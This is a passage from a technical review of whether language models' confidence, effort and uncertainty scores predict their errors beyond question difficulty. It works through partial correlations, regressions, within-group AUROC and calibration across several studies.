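Tracking difficulty also isn't enough for deciding which questions to pass to a stronger model. On the hardest group of E2H-AMC problems, GPT-5.4 answered 33% correctly and two smaller models answered none correctly. The stronger model helped more on the next hardest group, where it answered 69% correctly and the smaller models averaged 23%. Bao and colleagues therefore passed on only questions with moderate agreement across rewordings. This beat the best alternative by 0.3 to 4.4 percentage points in four tests. In three of them, the best alternative was random selection, which did better than rules based on solution length or token entropy.

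### Why these correlations do not settle the question

A score can correlate strongly with difficulty and still predict errors among equally hard questions. The partial correlation shows why. It measures the relationship between two variables after removing the part of each that a third variable predicts:

$$r_{se \cdot d} = \frac{r_{se} - r_{sd}\, r_{ed}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{sd}^2)(1 - r_{ed}^2)}}$$

Here *s* is the score, *e* is whether the answer is wrong, and *d* is the difficulty. Suppose the score and the errors each have a correlation of 0.5 with difficulty. If the correlation between score and errors is 0.25, the partial correlation is 0, and the score adds nothing to difficulty as a predictor of errors. If the correlation between score and errors is 0.45, the partial correlation is 0.27. The findings of Bao and colleagues concern *r<sub>sd</sub>*, the correlation between score and difficulty,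 which is the same in both cases.

A weak correlation between a score and difficulty also doesn't establish whether the score predicts errors among questions of similar difficulty. Difficulty can explain little of the relationship between mean token entropy and errors, but that relationship may be weak to begin with.

### Error prediction within difficulty groups

Devic and colleagues tested trace length and stated confidence on 10,000 problems from DeepMath, a collection of mathematics problems whose difficulty levels combine several ratings from GPT-4o. The reasoning model OpenThinker2-32B answered 86.3% of the problems correctly. Both scores had an AUROC above 0.5 within each of six difficulty groups, so neither predicts errors only by separating easy levels from hard ones. Both tended to do worse on the hardest problems, where the model was least accurate. Correct traces also got longer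 with each difficulty level, so length partly reflects difficulty.

*Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (Burleigh, 2026) used disagreement among human experts as a sign of difficulty. Three small language models judged whether high-school students had shown understanding of a mathematical idea in a conversation with a chatbot. Each model made 2,100 judgements and stated its confidence in each. Three experts had judged the same cases, and their majority vote served as the correct answer. They were unanimous on 90% of them.

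All three models stated lower confidence where the experts disagreed. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the average fell from 0.91 to 0.83. Confidence was also lower where the experts took longer to decide, with rank correlations between −0.18 and −0.43. The confidence scores therefore tracked how hard the cases were for people, but they also predicted errors among cases on which the experts agreed:

| Model | AUROC, all cases | Experts unanimous | Experts split |
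|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.857 | 0.876 | 0.620 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.757 | 0.778 | 0.595 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.678 | 0.720 | 0.512 |

For every model, confidence predicted errors slightly better among cases where the experts were unanimous than among all cases. If confidence had predicted errors mainly because it was lower on cases that divided the experts, it would have predicted them less well among the unanimous cases.

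The low values for split cases are harder to interpret, because the majority may be wrong when experts vote two to one, and random labelling errors pull an AUROC towards 0.5. If a fifth of the judgements labelled correct and a fifth of those labelled incorrect had the wrong label, a true AUROC of 0.70 would be measured as 0.62. The scores may also be worse at predicting errors on ambiguous cases. The data can't separate these explanations, and there were only 213 split cases.

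Using only two groups also controls for difficulty crudely, because the unanimous group contains nine-tenths of the cases, from obvious ones to ones that took the experts some thought. Burleigh warns that surface features could affect both people and models. For example, a long conversation may take an expert longer to judge and lower a model's confidence, even if the model does not detect the ambiguity that slows the expert down.

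### A regression with difficulty ratings

Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested models on 38 tasks in eight areas, including programming, science, languages and social reasoning. A standard set came from an older benchmark, BIG-Bench, and a hard set included questions from Humanity's Last Exam. After answering each question, a model rated its confidence from 1 to 10. It also gave other ratings, such as how much effort the task required and how able it was to do it.

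For an outside view of difficulty, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.7, which was not among the 12 models, rate each question from 1 (very hard) to 10 (very easy). It did this once for a typical language model and once for a typical college graduate. They then fitted this regression separately for each of the 12 models:

$$\Pr(\text{correct}) = \sigma(\beta_0 + \beta_1 d_{\text{LLM}} + \beta_2 d_{\text{human}} + \beta_3 c)$$

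The function *σ*(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>) turns any number into a probability. The variables *d*<sub>LLM</sub> and *d*<sub>human</sub> are Claude's two ratings, and *c* is the stated confidence, all rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The coefficient *β*<sub>3</sub> measures how strongly confidence predicts errors among questions with the same ratings.

On the standard tasks, *β*<sub>3</sub> averaged 0.250. An increase of one standard deviation in confidence therefore multiplies the odds of a correct answer by *e*<sup>0.25</sup>, or 1.28, which would raise a 50% chance of being right to 56%. Controlling for prompt and response length instead of difficulty gave a coefficient of 0.576, and the same increase in confidence would then raise the chance from 50% to 64%.

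To measure how much confidence improves the prediction, the researchers fitted each regression with and without it and compared McFadden's pseudo-*R*<sup>2</sup>:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\log L_{\text{model}}}{\log L_{\text{null}}}$$

Here *L*<sub>model</sub> is the probability that the fitted regression gives to the observed results, and *L*<sub>null</sub> is the probability given by a model that predicts the same chance of success for every question. The measure is similar to the share of variance explained in ordinary regression, though its values tend to be lower. The table gives averages over the 12 models.

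| Controls | *β*<sub>3</sub>, standard | Added *R*<sup>2</sup>, standard | *β*<sub>3</sub>, hard | Added *R*<sup>2</sup>, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and response length | 0.576 | 0.058 | 1.037 | 0.067 |
| Difficulty for a language model | 0.243 | 0.010 | 0.395 | 0.011 |
| Difficulty for a graduate | 0.348 | 0.018 | 0.432 | 0.013 |
| Both difficulty ratings | 0.250 | 0.010 | 0.360 | 0.010 |

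Confidence improves error prediction under every control, but only by about 0.01 when the regression includes Claude's rating of difficulty for language models. With that control, the coefficient for confidence on the hard tasks was statistically significant for only six of the 12 models. It was significant for all 12 when the control was length.

These regressions test almost directly whether confidence scores only reflect question difficulty, because Claude's rating serves as an outside observer's judgment of difficulty. Even if confidence adds little *R*<sup>2</sup>, it may still predict errors well for someone who doesn't have Claude's rating.

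The paper's main claim is that effort ratings predict errors better than confidence does. That advantage depends largely on difficulty. When the control was length, on the standard tasks, effort added 0.088 and confidence added 0.058. When the controls were both difficulty ratings, effort added 0.0075 and confidence added 0.0098. The 12 models' effort ratings also ranked the tasks more similarly than their confidence ratings did, so effort ratings seem to reflect difficulty that the models have in common.

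Effort ratings depend partly on the model, since larger models gave lower effort ratings on the same tasks. Bhattacharyya and colleagues see this as tentative evidence of deeper self-monitoring. But a model that had learned only that it is generally capable could lower its ratings equally on every question, which would not help identify its errors.

The researchers also measured how much accuracy varied from task to task for each model and subject area. Ratings of confidence, effort, ability and understanding all predicted errors better where accuracy varied more, with correlations between 0.47 and 0.54. A test that combines very easy and very hard tasks will therefore tend to inflate the AUROC of these ratings compared with a test of tasks of similar difficulty.

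Bhattacharyya and colleagues never control for length and difficulty in the same regression. Harder questions tend to get longer answers, so the two controls overlap. The results do not show how much confidence would improve error prediction once both are known.

### Choosing to answer or delegate

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, studied models' decisions instead of asking for their confidence. Each of 17 models first took a test, then played a game in which it could answer each question itself or pass it to a teammate. The goal was to maximize the team's correct answers. The prompt showed the teammate's results on 50 earlier questions. A model that can tell which questions it is likely to get wrong should delegate those.

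The decision to answer works as a confidence score with two values. Ackerman calculated its partial correlation with whether the model answered the same question correctly in the first test. The controls included question length and the share of non-letter characters. They also included subject and human difficulty ratings for the science questions, and topic and answer type for the factual questions. For models that return token probabilities, Ackerman also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

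Many models showed a significant partial correlation on at least some of the four question sets, but the highest was 0.3. The decisions therefore accounted for at most about 9% (0.3 squared) of the variation in correctness that the controls left unexplained. Newer models generally did better. All the models tested date from 2024 or 2025, so the results may understate what current models can do.

The decisions matched the models' token probabilities more closely. On multiple-choice questions, the partial correlation between the decision and the entropy over the answer options reached nearly 0.5. This suggests that the decisions draw on something related to the model's own uncertainty, beyond visible signs of difficulty. But it doesn't show that this uncertainty predicts errors well, and the AUROC of the token probabilities was only between 0.5 and 0.75.

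Visible signs of difficulty often influenced the decision to delegate at least as much as the model's own uncertainty did, and they could be misleading. Nearly 30% of the features that significantly predicted delegation were associated with better performance. For example, several models delegated more often when a factual question asked for a number, although they did better than average on those questions.

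Ackerman also asked the models to state their confidence before answering. Compared with the game decisions, stated confidence usually depended more on signs of difficulty and less on answer entropy. This fits the regressions by Bhattacharyya and colleagues, in which stated confidence added little beyond a difficulty rating. An important limit is that only the science questions had human difficulty ratings, so the study used rougher proxies for difficulty on the factual questions.

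### What imperfect difficulty labels leave behind

When difficulty levels are coarse, a score that measures only difficulty can still predict errors within a level. Suppose one level contains 100 questions that a model has a 60% chance of answering correctly and 100 that it has a 20% chance of answering correctly. The uncertainty score is 0.4 for each of the easier questions and 0.8 for each of the harder ones. The expected 80 correct and 120 incorrect answers form 9,600 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The incorrect answer has the higher score in 4,800 pairs, the two scores tie in 4,000, and the correct answer has the higher score in 800. The AUROC within the level is therefore 0.71, although the score depends only on difficulty. For the same reason, an AUROC above 0.5 within the DeepMath levels does not prove that a score measures more than difficulty.

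Inaccurate difficulty labels have a similar effect. Suppose true difficulty has a correlation of 0.7 with a score and 0.5 with model errors, and the score and errors are related only through difficulty. The correlation between the score and errors is then 0.35, and controlling for true difficulty would reduce it to 0. But if the label has a correlation of only 0.5 with true difficulty, controlling for the label reduces it only to 0.29. On E2H-AMC, the correlation between the models' error rates and the human labels was also about 0.5.

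Difficulty labels made by a language model can also be misleading, because a strong model may rate a question as easy when weaker models often fail it. If the tested model's confidence drops on such a question, confidence will seem to add information beyond difficulty in the regression, when it is really reflecting difficulty that the label missed. Bhattacharyya and colleagues recognise that ratings from a single model may not reflect true difficulty and suggest combining several raters or using human ratings. Measuring difficulty by the error rate across many other models avoids ratings altogether, but with only seven other models, that rate can take just eight values.

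Controlling for difficulty can also remove too much, depending on which reference models researchers use to measure it. If the reference models are close relatives of the tested model, they probably share many gaps in its knowledge, so their error rate reflects those gaps as well as general difficulty. Holding that rate fixed removes some of the model-specific knowledge that the test was meant to detect. In the extreme case, researchers could measure difficulty by the tested model's own success rate over many attempts. A score could then do well only by distinguishing the model's correct attempts from its incorrect ones.

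### Calibration within groups

A model can also be well calibrated overall but miscalibrated at each level of difficulty. *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores* (Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which every answer has a confidence of 0.8. In one group of questions 65% of the answers are correct, and in another, equally large group 95% are. Overall accuracy is 80%, so the calibration error is zero, but the model is overconfident by 15 points on the first group and underconfident by 15 points on the second. If the first group contains hard questions and the second easy ones, this is the pattern that Michael and colleagues found in commercial models.

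Manggala and colleagues propose requiring scores to be calibrated within each group of question-answer pairs. They form the groups automatically by converting each pair into a vector and dividing the vector space into regions, then recalibrate the scores separately in each region. The method requires labelled examples from every region and can overfit in small ones.

A score that meets this requirement can still reflect only how difficult the questions are. In the example, assigning a confidence of 0.65 to every answer in the first group and 0.95 to every answer in the second would be perfectly calibrated in both groups, but it would not separate right answers from wrong ones within either group.
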